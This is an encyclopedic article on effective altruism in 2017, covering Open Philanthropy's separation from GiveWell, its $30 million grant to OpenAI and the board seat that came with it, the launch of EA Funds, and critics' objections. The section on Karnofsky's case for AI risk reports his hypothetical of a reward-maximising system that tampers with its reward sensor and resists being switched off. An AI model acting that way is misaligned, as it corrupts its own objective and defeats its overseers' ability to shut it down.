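# Effective altruism in 2017: EA Funds, the OpenAI grant and the Handbook dispute

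## The organisations, the money and Open Philanthropy's separation from GiveWell

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to "figure out how to benefit others as much as possible", as the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill put it in *Effective Altruism* (2017), and then acts on the answer. It rests on the belief that some ways of helping achieve far more than others for the same money. A donor who gives ten times as much to a charity that is ten times as effective does a hundred times as much good.

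MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. It had 23 members at its launch and almost 2,000 by 2016. Both founders had read Peter Singer on the duty to relieve poverty. The movement draws heavily on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but members may also care about equality or rights.

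In 2017 the movement had four main cause areas, or broad problems that people could give money to or work on. Global poverty was the oldest, and its donors paid for things like malaria nets and deworming pills. Others worked on the welfare of farm animals, chiefly chickens, which farms raise by the billion. Some worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, with artificial intelligence and pandemics among their main concerns. The fourth cause was growing the movement itself, since a new member might bring in decades of donations or work.

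People who accept the central idea can still disagree about all of this. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced much of the disagreement to questions that are very hard to settle, such as how much a chicken matters. Some people give chickens essentially no moral weight, while others give them 1 to 10% of a human's weight or more, and donors can't determine the right weight from a trial or survey. By early 2017 Open Philanthropy's grantees had won cage-free pledges from American food companies that would benefit more than 250 million hens a year. A donor who gives a hen 1% of a human's weight would count that as equivalent to helping more than 2.5 million people a year, while a donor who gives hens no weight would count it as worth nothing.

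Future people raise the same kind of difficulty. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy named three "worldviews" among which it had to divide its money. Under one, grants were judged by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects, under another by how much they helped people fairly soon, and under the third by how much they helped people and animals fairly soon. A malaria net does very well if the aim is to help people fairly soon, but its value for the long term depends on distant effects that nobody has measured.

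### Who did what, and who paid

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007, researches charities and publishes a short list of recommendations. A few thousand donors, large and small, pay for the research. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give away their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, investigated causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for most of the grants and most of the running costs. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that began in Oxford, ran Giving What We Can and the EA Global conferences with money from individual donors and, from 2017, Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours gave free career advice to talented young people who wanted to do good through their work. It raised about $1 million in the year to February 2017, and Open Philanthropy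 then gave it $1.125 million.

Open Philanthropy granted CEA $2.5 million, when CEA had spent less than $5 million in its entire history (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for Effective Altruism*, 2017). Open Philanthropy planned to keep its share below half of CEA's budget. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was also a trustee of CEA (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, 2017). Open Philanthropy's staff still criticised CEA, writing that it had used "overly aggressive marketing" in the past. They also called some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought the documents gave the organisation too much credit for changes in people's careers (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

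Open Philanthropy's recommended grants grew from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. The 2016 figure excludes $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. For 2017, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported well over $100 million, plus about $90 million for GiveWell's top charities and for younger projects that might eventually join them.

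Huw Thomas's write-up of the 2017 EA Survey reported $9.8 million in donations for 2016 from 1,019 respondents. The mean was $9,510 per respondent and the median was $655, because a few very large donors pulled up the average and many respondents were students. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* covered donations made in 2017. People who gave $1,000 or less supplied about $268,000, or 1.5% of the money, which implies a total of about $18 million. The 0.7% of donors who gave more than $100,000 supplied 57% of the total.

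| Giving | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, apart from GiveWell's charities | over $100 million | well over $100 million |
| Good Ventures to GiveWell's recommended charities | $50.4 million | $75.1 million |
| All other donors to those charities, as GiveWell tracked them | $38.2 million | $42.4 million |
| Respondents to the EA Survey, to any charity | $9.8 million | about $18 million |

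The rows overlap because many survey respondents gave to GiveWell's charities. Many members didn't fill in the survey, and GiveWell's years run from February to January. Even so, one couple's foundation gave roughly ten times as much in 2017 as all the survey's respondents combined. It was also the largest single source of the $117.5 million that GiveWell (2018) tracked to its recommended charities that year.

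### Hits-based giving and the case for AI

GiveWell asks for strong evidence that a programme works before it recommends a charity, and it publishes the analysis so that donors can check it. Open Philanthropy's staff practised what they called hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. They reasoned in terms of expected value, which is the sum of the good in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If one $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would rate them equally. It would also back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success were large enough.

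There are precedents for funding work without strong evidence in advance that it will succeed. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research into crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

The approach gives up some ordinary safeguards, though. Open Philanthropy's staff did not insist on strong evidence or defer to expert opinion. Nor did they put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people who best understood a neglected idea would often be their friends. Instead, they disclosed such ties to decision-makers and looked for the best counterarguments. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think the staff overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they were right. The approach also makes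 it hard to learn from results, because when a funder expects most grants to fail, one more failure is weak evidence that it chose badly, and successes may take decades.

AI was Open Philanthropy's biggest commitment of 2016 in senior staff time, though not necessarily in money. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He then assessed the cause against Open Philanthropy's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether useful work was possible).

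Karnofsky argued for the importance of AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He expected AI to be good for the world on balance, but saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a capable system might cause an accident by pursuing the goal its programmers had written down instead of the one they had in mind. His example was a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. It might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the behaviour might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough and had enough access to the real world. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall,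 but he thought the stakes were large enough for the risk to matter.

He thought the field was neglected because only a few organisations worked on these risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism and few with ties to mainstream AI research. His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. If transformative AI was a century away, safety research done in 2016 might well be useless by the time anyone needed it. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year estimate and partly because he had learned from researchers about concrete technical problems that people could already work on.

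Much depends on that 10%, and Karnofsky admitted that he could not share all the important inputs to it, so readers had to take some of it on trust. His staff looked for critics, speaking to 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached, and met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably favoured the cause. Karnofsky's own reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber" and the worry that more attention to the risks could lead to premature regulation.

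Grants on AI risk totalled about $11 million in 2016, half of which went to start a research centre at Berkeley. In 2017 they totalled about $40 million, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI.

### From GiveWell Labs to a separate company

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs, a division set up in 2011 that could consider any giving opportunity, in any field, without applying GiveWell's strict criteria for top charities. Tuna had already joined GiveWell's board when Good Ventures became the division's funding partner.

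GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. GiveWell and Good Ventures ran the project as partners and wanted a name that belonged to neither of them. They also wanted to start separating its brand from GiveWell's, since the project had become "something extremely different" from finding proven charities for the global poor. At that stage the project had only a name, a logo and a website of its own, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures.

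Karnofsky had hoped to complete the legal separation by the end of 2016, but it proved more complicated than he expected, partly because members of GiveWell's board had roles on both sides. GiveWell planned to sell the project's assets to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC. Tuna would fund the company and help govern it, Karnofsky would work for it, and Hassenfeld would sit on its board.

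GiveWell therefore kept all three out of the discussions and votes on the sale. Four other directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, formed a committee to negotiate the terms. Outside lawyers advised GiveWell, and a valuation firm estimated what the assets were worth. On 25 April 2017 the board members without a conflict of interest unanimously approved the main terms. The price was $2.65 million, which the board judged to be fair market value for the assets, including intellectual property. The sale closed on 31 May and the separation took effect on 1 June.

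Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the new company. He stepped down as co-executive director of GiveWell, and Hassenfeld became its sole executive director. Few people's daily work changed, since by 2016 most staff already worked on only one of the two projects.

Karnofsky (2017) announced the split on 12 June in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. He wrote that the link with GiveWell had misled some people about what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, because they assumed it needed the kind of evidence GiveWell required. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants might damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work. With separate finances, donors could support one organisation without the other. Karnofsky added that the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had first met in 2017.

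Open Philanthropy chose to be a limited liability company even though it did not expect to make a profit. As a private foundation, it could have offered a tax deduction to whoever paid its running costs, but the law would have limited the time its staff could spend on opportunities outside ordinary charities. Karnofsky wanted them to be free to pursue such opportunities. Open Philanthropy had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and he could imagine recommending support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. The company would employ the staff and recommend grants, which Good Ventures or another charitable fund would normally pay. It pledged any profits from its first three years to GiveWell's top charities.

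The change made the company somewhat less open, because it would no longer file the tax returns required of American non-profits, although the charities that paid out the grants still would. Karnofsky promised to keep publishing the reasoning behind major decisions, including doubts and setbacks.

The two organisations remained close. They shared an office until at least March 2019, and the new company planned to donate GiveWell's space. Hassenfeld continued to spend 10 to 20% of his time on Open Philanthropy, and about nine other GiveWell employees did some work for it, tracking their hours so that each organisation paid its share. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board. According to GiveWell's accounts, about a third of its $4.6 million in expenses in 2017 went to Open Philanthropy, mostly in the months before the split.

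Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. According to a statement by GiveWell (2017), last updated in December 2025, the two organisations have separate finances, staff and boards, although Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's.

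## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, shortly before its separation from GiveWell took effect, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures paid the grant, and its record, *OpenAI — General Support*, gives the purpose as general support, so OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Under the same arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

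OpenAI was then a non-profit, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, had launched with others in December 2015. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, though most of its work went into making AI more capable. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders, other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers.

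### The published case

Open Philanthropy's staff thought that funding OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. They wanted a close relationship with an industry organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, seemed to clearly qualify. A third organisation, Vicarious, published too little about its work for them to judge.

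They gave several reasons for caring about such labs. If companies pulled ahead of universities, safety researchers would increasingly need to work inside one to be effective. Other scientists would take safety work more seriously if a leading lab did it. The labs could also help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He could also introduce OpenAI's staff to groups that worked on AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, in turn, expected to get to know top researchers and learn which kinds of work were most likely to reduce the risks.

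The staff knew that readers would wonder about the size of the grant, but wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain their full thinking. Part of their reasoning was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, they thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky put the chance of such an early arrival at 10% or more, and hits-based giving allows for odds like that. The staff also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought that a close relationship with OpenAI would prepare them for more situations than any single line of research could. They usually avoided supplying too much of an organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large donors.

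Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed on one large point, which was how widely to share AI. When OpenAI launched, its founders stressed distributing AI broadly as a way to reduce the risks. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post that Open Philanthropy listed among its sources, set out the main objection. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, wide access stops anyone from gaining too much power by being its only owner. But if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it (a "hard takeoff"), wide access lets the most careless developer get there first. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that broad distribution might be a good strategy, or that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the case for security, and the staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement. They still expected new ones, and saw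 the difference in outlook as a reason for the partnership because it would lead to productive discussion.

The two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in identifying OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs, but readers couldn't tell how much weight Amodei's and Christiano's opinions had carried.

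### The price of a board seat

Some people thought $30 million was a bargain for a seat on OpenAI's board, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else for the seat, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support.

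He was worried about someone who didn't already follow AI safety and was deciding a year later where to put their money. That person would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its work on AI risk and take this as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded other safety organisations, and if those organisations did not speak up about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would assume that everyone agreed.

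Hoffman also said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and this matches the totals. Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million for work on AI risk in 2016 and, excluding the OpenAI grant, about $10 million in 2017. It had barely begun to fund the field before then. Even including grants made after Hoffman wrote, the other grants add up to only about 70% of what OpenAI received. One of his readers recalled commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complaining that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older group that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI, had received a sixtieth as much as OpenAI.

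Other readers offered kinder explanations. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Dario Amodei, suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat for free, but charged for it so that it could more easily turn others away. The blogger also doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and its pick of researchers. Hoffman replied that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given, and that most of the alternatives assumed it had misled the public.

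Another reader pointed out that OpenAI did not have $1 billion in the bank, and later figures support this. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's account that Musk donated under $45 million while it was a non-profit and other donors gave over $90 million. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore nearer a fifth than 3%. The grant was also large relative to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI had about 40 staff at the start of 2017. In a message that July, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, its research leader Ilya Sutskever estimated that expanding its computing cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million or $6 million to run it for a year.

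This weakens Hoffman's argument that the price was trivial, but he also wrote that if the grant did expand OpenAI, it expanded an organisation that was making AI more dangerous.

Years later Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for the grant, wrote on the EA Forum that there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would never have got going without it. He had looked back at old messages and talked to Karnofsky. He thought OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other funders would have given more. As he remembered it, Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. Moskovitz was defending his own grant, and his account relies on private messages.

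It also does not answer the critics' main worry, which was that more money might have bought faster progress. Most of them did not think OpenAI would have failed without the grant. One forum user compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those invented numbers, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. The user accepted that the gain would be small if OpenAI could raise far more money elsewhere, which Moskovitz believed it could. He had sat on the board of Vicarious and had seen investors fund a pure research lab on the basis of a good story and modest milestones.

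### Whether OpenAI made the world less safe

Earlier that April, Hoffman had argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the research did lead there, a second strong lab made a race with DeepMind more likely. A lab with a comfortable lead has time to check its work, but one with a close rival may skip safety steps for fear of finishing second, and the rival may then hurry too. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

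Hoffman thought OpenAI's research probably did not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI drew money, talent and public attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-term problem. It would also take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

Christiano replied in a comment on the post, speaking for himself. He agreed that many groups are harder to coordinate than few, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. In his view, a newcomer with good intentions might improve cooperation about as easily as harm it, so the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than its rivals. He argued that someone in Musk's position who expected Google to behave badly would be unlikely to leave the field to Google. Christiano also thought openness mattered little for alignment, because future advanced research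 would depend much more on hardware and skilled researchers than on research results from 2017.

Other readers objected that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had strong labs. One argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI turned a field with one leader into a contest. They do less to answer the charge of diversion, and on that point Christiano himself conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time.

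Sarah Constantin, another commenter, objected to how Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI, writing that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism". She didn't mind a funder finding candidates through friends, but thought it should then judge them by impersonal criteria. Open Philanthropy's write-up contained no survey of the people and organisations working on AI safety. She named Stuart Russell as a more obvious recipient, although Open Philanthropy had already paid to start his research centre at Berkeley. Her strongest point was that a funder can't easily show the public that its money did any good when it backs the organisation it can influence most and exerts that influence in private.

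### Karnofsky's years on the board

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how closely the two organizations still agreed about the risks.

Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed four: Karnofsky, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. Karnofsky then had one vote in four, his largest share. The board had eight members by the end of 2020, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber, 2023), which reconstructed the membership from tax filings and archived web pages.

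The most specific evidence of how Karnofsky used his board seat dates from September 2017, when Musk and OpenAI's other leaders were discussing a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, emailed Musk that Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Karnofsky's apparent objection doesn't seem to have decided the matter. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, the plan collapsed that month because Musk wanted absolute control and the others refused.

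In a charter prepared in April 2018, OpenAI's leaders promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI that was better than humans at most valuable work, and to help it instead. They also expected to publish less of their research as safety and security concerns grew. Both commitments would have pleased Open Philanthropy, but they may not have been Karnofsky's doing, because OpenAI's leaders had motives of their own. Brockman had told Musk in January that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must put more effort into safety and try to remain a non-profit.

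In March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit, whose board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. On paper, this gave outside directors such as Karnofsky considerable power, but how he used it is mostly private. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. According to hearsay from one forum user, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff said that the seat had led to good changes which a confidentiality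 agreement kept secret.

OpenAI's importance is much easier to establish. In December 2018 Musk told its leaders that it had a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Microsoft then provided the resources, investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Musk's lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Open Philanthropy had picked out one of the most important AI companies in the world when the company had a few dozen employees.

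Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped to found a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Before the Amodeis left, Dario and other researchers tried and failed to get the board to push Altman out, according to news reporting quoted by Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela, stayed on the board until autumn 2021, when he resigned, citing a potential conflict of interest over Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce his resignation at the time, and Loeber could date it only to about October or November, from edits to OpenAI's website. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board in September, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose her to take over a permanent seat. A reader objected that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated a successor but not imposed one.

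In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that they had not wanted to slow its work. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Karnofsky had left the board before the launch, but the testimony suggests that a board seat gave less oversight of OpenAI than Open Philanthropy had hoped to get from its grant. In 2025 OpenAI restructured again, converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public good as well as profit, and renaming the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. Musk argued that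 the turn to profit had betrayed the purpose of his donations. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considered the grant neither among Open Philanthropy's better ones nor among its worse ones. He agreed that faster progress left less time to prepare for dangerous AI, but thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than a company that might have taken its place. He has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. One defender of the grant on the EA Forum called it quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, but guessed that people with effective altruist motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The defender thought the money had sped up AI very little, and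 that the grant had not led most of those people to work there. If Open Philanthropy's endorsement led even a few of them to OpenAI, the endorsement may have had more effect than the $30 million, as Hoffman feared in 2017.

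## EA Funds and EA Grants: new ways to give money away

In February 2017, a month before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) proposed that ordinary donors let staff of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell decide where to give their money. MacAskill, then CEA's chief executive, described the plan in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). Donors who wanted to do better than GiveWell's recommended charities had to choose a cause, find the best programmes within it, and then find a good charity that still needed money. MacAskill thought this was hard even for committed members. Some had already begun to delegate by giving through Beckstead's EA Giving Group or by entering a lottery whose winner decided where everyone's money went. He hoped that members who acted together could have the influence of a major foundation.

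### How a donation reached a charity

EA Funds opened on 28 February with four funds. Donors chose how to divide a gift among them and made one payment to CEA. Each fund's manager recommended grants, CEA's trustees approved them, and CEA sent the money to the charities. Donors in Britain and the United States could claim tax relief, but they gave up ownership of the money. Kerry Vaughan (2017), in CEA's *EA Funds beta launch*, warned them that this meant trusting CEA, which might have to decide, for example, what to do with the money left in a fund if its manager resigned.

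| Fund | Manager | Donations by April 2017 | First grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell | $311,562 | Everything to the Against Malaria Foundation |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard, Open Philanthropy | $161,824 | The first $180,000, to nine groups |
| Long-Term Future | Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy | $118,342 | $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
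| EA Community | Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy | $74,704 | None yet |

CEA called the launch a three-month trial and planned to judge it mainly by recurring donations and feedback from the community.

The main argument for the funds was division of labour. Donors, whose values might differ, could concentrate on choosing the most important cause and leave the rest to people who worked on it full time. Open Philanthropy's staff also knew what the largest funder in each field was about to do, so they could see which funding gaps would remain. Vaughan pointed to Beckstead's record with the EA Giving Group, an early funder of several organisations that effective altruists now thought well of. The group asked for at least $5,000, while EA Funds had no minimum.

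Vaughan also expected the funds to pay for projects that Open Philanthropy found awkward to support. Some were too small or too urgent to be worth taking to Karnofsky and Tuna for approval, and others might have hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation. A fund with many donors could also support organisations that already got as large a share of their budget from Open Philanthropy as it was willing to provide.

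### Was displacing Open Philanthropy's money a good worst case?

Larks, a forum user, asked when the money would ever go anywhere different, given that the managers already directed grants for big funders. CEA replied that donors would have done well even if it didn't, an argument that came from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a charity $100,000, but cuts its grant to $90,000 because a fund manager gives the charity $10,000 from EA Funds. The charity receives the same total, and Open Philanthropy has $10,000 more to spend. The donors have in effect paid for the "last dollar", the least valuable grants that Open Philanthropy will make before its money runs out. Open Philanthropy's "very tentative, unstable guess" was that even those grants would do more good than gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

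As an invented example, $10,000 might do 100 units of good if it buys malaria nets and 120 units as Open Philanthropy's last $10,000, so displacement does 20% more good than the nets. But that last $10,000 may not be spent for a long time. According to EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?*, Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion available. At its 2016 rate of around $100 million a year, the money would last a century, and even at $500 million a year it would last 20 years, before counting investment returns. By then, there might be a 30% chance that the good opportunities have gone or that Open Philanthropy's aims have moved away from the donor's. If the $10,000 would do only 40 units of good in that case, its expected value falls to 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 = 96 units, less than the 100 from the nets.

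The launch post had left out this delay, and CEA later listed the omission among its mistakes and added a warning to the website.

Displacement could also undo the donor's choice of cause. If a donor gives $10,000 for hens and Open Philanthropy cuts its own grant for hens by the same amount, the freed money returns to reserves that also pay for work on AI and pandemics. A donor who doubts the case for AI might object to that. Vaughan wrote that the managers would treat the donations as extra money for the cause, which would solve the problem by preventing displacement.

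### The review and the first grants

CEA decided to continue before the three months ended. Vaughan's *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) reported $672,925 from 403 donors, plus $26,861 in monthly recurring donations. This was more than CEA had expected, although $250,000 came from one new donor whom MacAskill had met. The others gave about $1,050 on average.

The evidence that donors were doing more good was weaker. CEA asked them how likely it was that they were doing more good than if they had given where they otherwise would have. Only 23 people answered, and their average answer was 7.6 out of 10. CEA described feedback as positive overall and at first suggested that most criticism concerned the wording of the website. Readers objected that people had raised conflicts of interest and the concentration of power, and Vaughan agreed and changed the post.

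Of the first grants, Bollard's came closest to the original case for EA Funds. He gave $30,000 to The Humane League and smaller sums to two other groups that already got about half their budgets from Open Philanthropy, and he funded research on wild animal welfare whose previous funding had ended. Hassenfeld sent everything to GiveWell's top recommendation because Good Ventures was already paying for all of GiveWell's newer projects. One reader was "shocked", since a donor could have given to the same charity without the fund. Another took the decision as weak evidence that malaria nets were the best option and was glad that Hassenfeld had not invented work to justify the role.

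Beckstead's grant went to a new organisation that helped researchers working on existential risk. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. The fund held less than a third of that, so Beckstead supplied the rest from the EA Giving Group and another account. CEA had promised this kind of quick support for new groups, but Beckstead might well have found the whole sum without EA Funds.

By mid-December donors had given the four funds over $2 million, and the funds had paid out about $1.1 million, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017). Donors had also given about $600,000 through the site to charities they picked themselves. CEA admitted it had been slow to publish grant reports and that managers had no easy way to see how much their funds held. A software fault had also charged about 20 donors twice, and CEA refunded them.

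### Objections to the managers

All three managers came from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. MacAskill said CEA respected these organisations' judgement most, though he accepted that the funds might lose the benefit of more varied views. Vaughan added that nobody knew how much the funds would raise, and that people who already studied these fields could manage a small fund without wasting much time. If the project continued, CEA aimed for no more than half of the managers to be Open Philanthropy staff.

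One person who raised money for projects had noticed donors moving to the funds. This saved everyone time, but if a manager wrongly turned a project down, there was nobody left to ask. Vaughan shared the worry but also saw an advantage in having fewer funders, because when there are many, someone with a harmful project needs to persuade only one of them. Another reader answered that a shared veto would give the same protection without letting a few people control all the money.

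Beckstead's position drew particular concern. He ran two of the four funds, one of which could give money to CEA, and he was one of the trustees who approved the funds' grants. He had also investigated Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million grant to CEA and was due to recommend in November whether to renew it. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)*, which reproduces a later Open Philanthropy write-up, dates the grant to March 2017, within weeks of the funds' launch.

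CEA had disclosed from the start that he was a trustee. When a reader asked whether he might favour CEA over a group that wanted to do similar work, Vaughan said the trustee would probably be "unintentionally biased in CEA's favor". Vaughan also knew him as a careful and objective decision-maker, but advised people not to give to the EA Community Fund if they lacked the information to trust him. This advice was honest, but it did not protect CEA's competitors.

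Open Philanthropy published Beckstead's forecasts with the grant, which allows one small check on his view of CEA. He gave a 7% chance that Giving What We Can would have fewer than 3,500 members on 1 January 2018, and a 71% chance that it would have between 3,500 and 5,000. It had about 3,280 in mid-December. One missed forecast is weak evidence of bias, especially as CEA had decided to stress the seriousness of the pledge over recruiting new members.

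### "Effective Altruism is self-recommending"

In April, Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* compared the movement to a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart for earning good-behaviour stickers, then found her covering it with stickers herself.

Hoffman wrote that GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and by the money donors gave on its advice. Those figures showed how much people trusted GiveWell, not how much good the money did. GiveWell also predicted what each charity would achieve and checked that it carried out the work, but as far as he could tell, nobody had later checked whether the predicted benefits appeared. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity that helped with vaccine deliveries in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and had directed over $2 million to it. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt its original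 conclusion, yet still counted the money as part of its impact.

Hoffman argued that GiveWell had used its reputation to win trust for Open Philanthropy, whose grants were harder to check, and that CEA was now asking the public to trust Open Philanthropy's staff with still more. He compared this to a confidence game, in which each round of trust is used to justify the next, though he did not think all such arrangements were bad.

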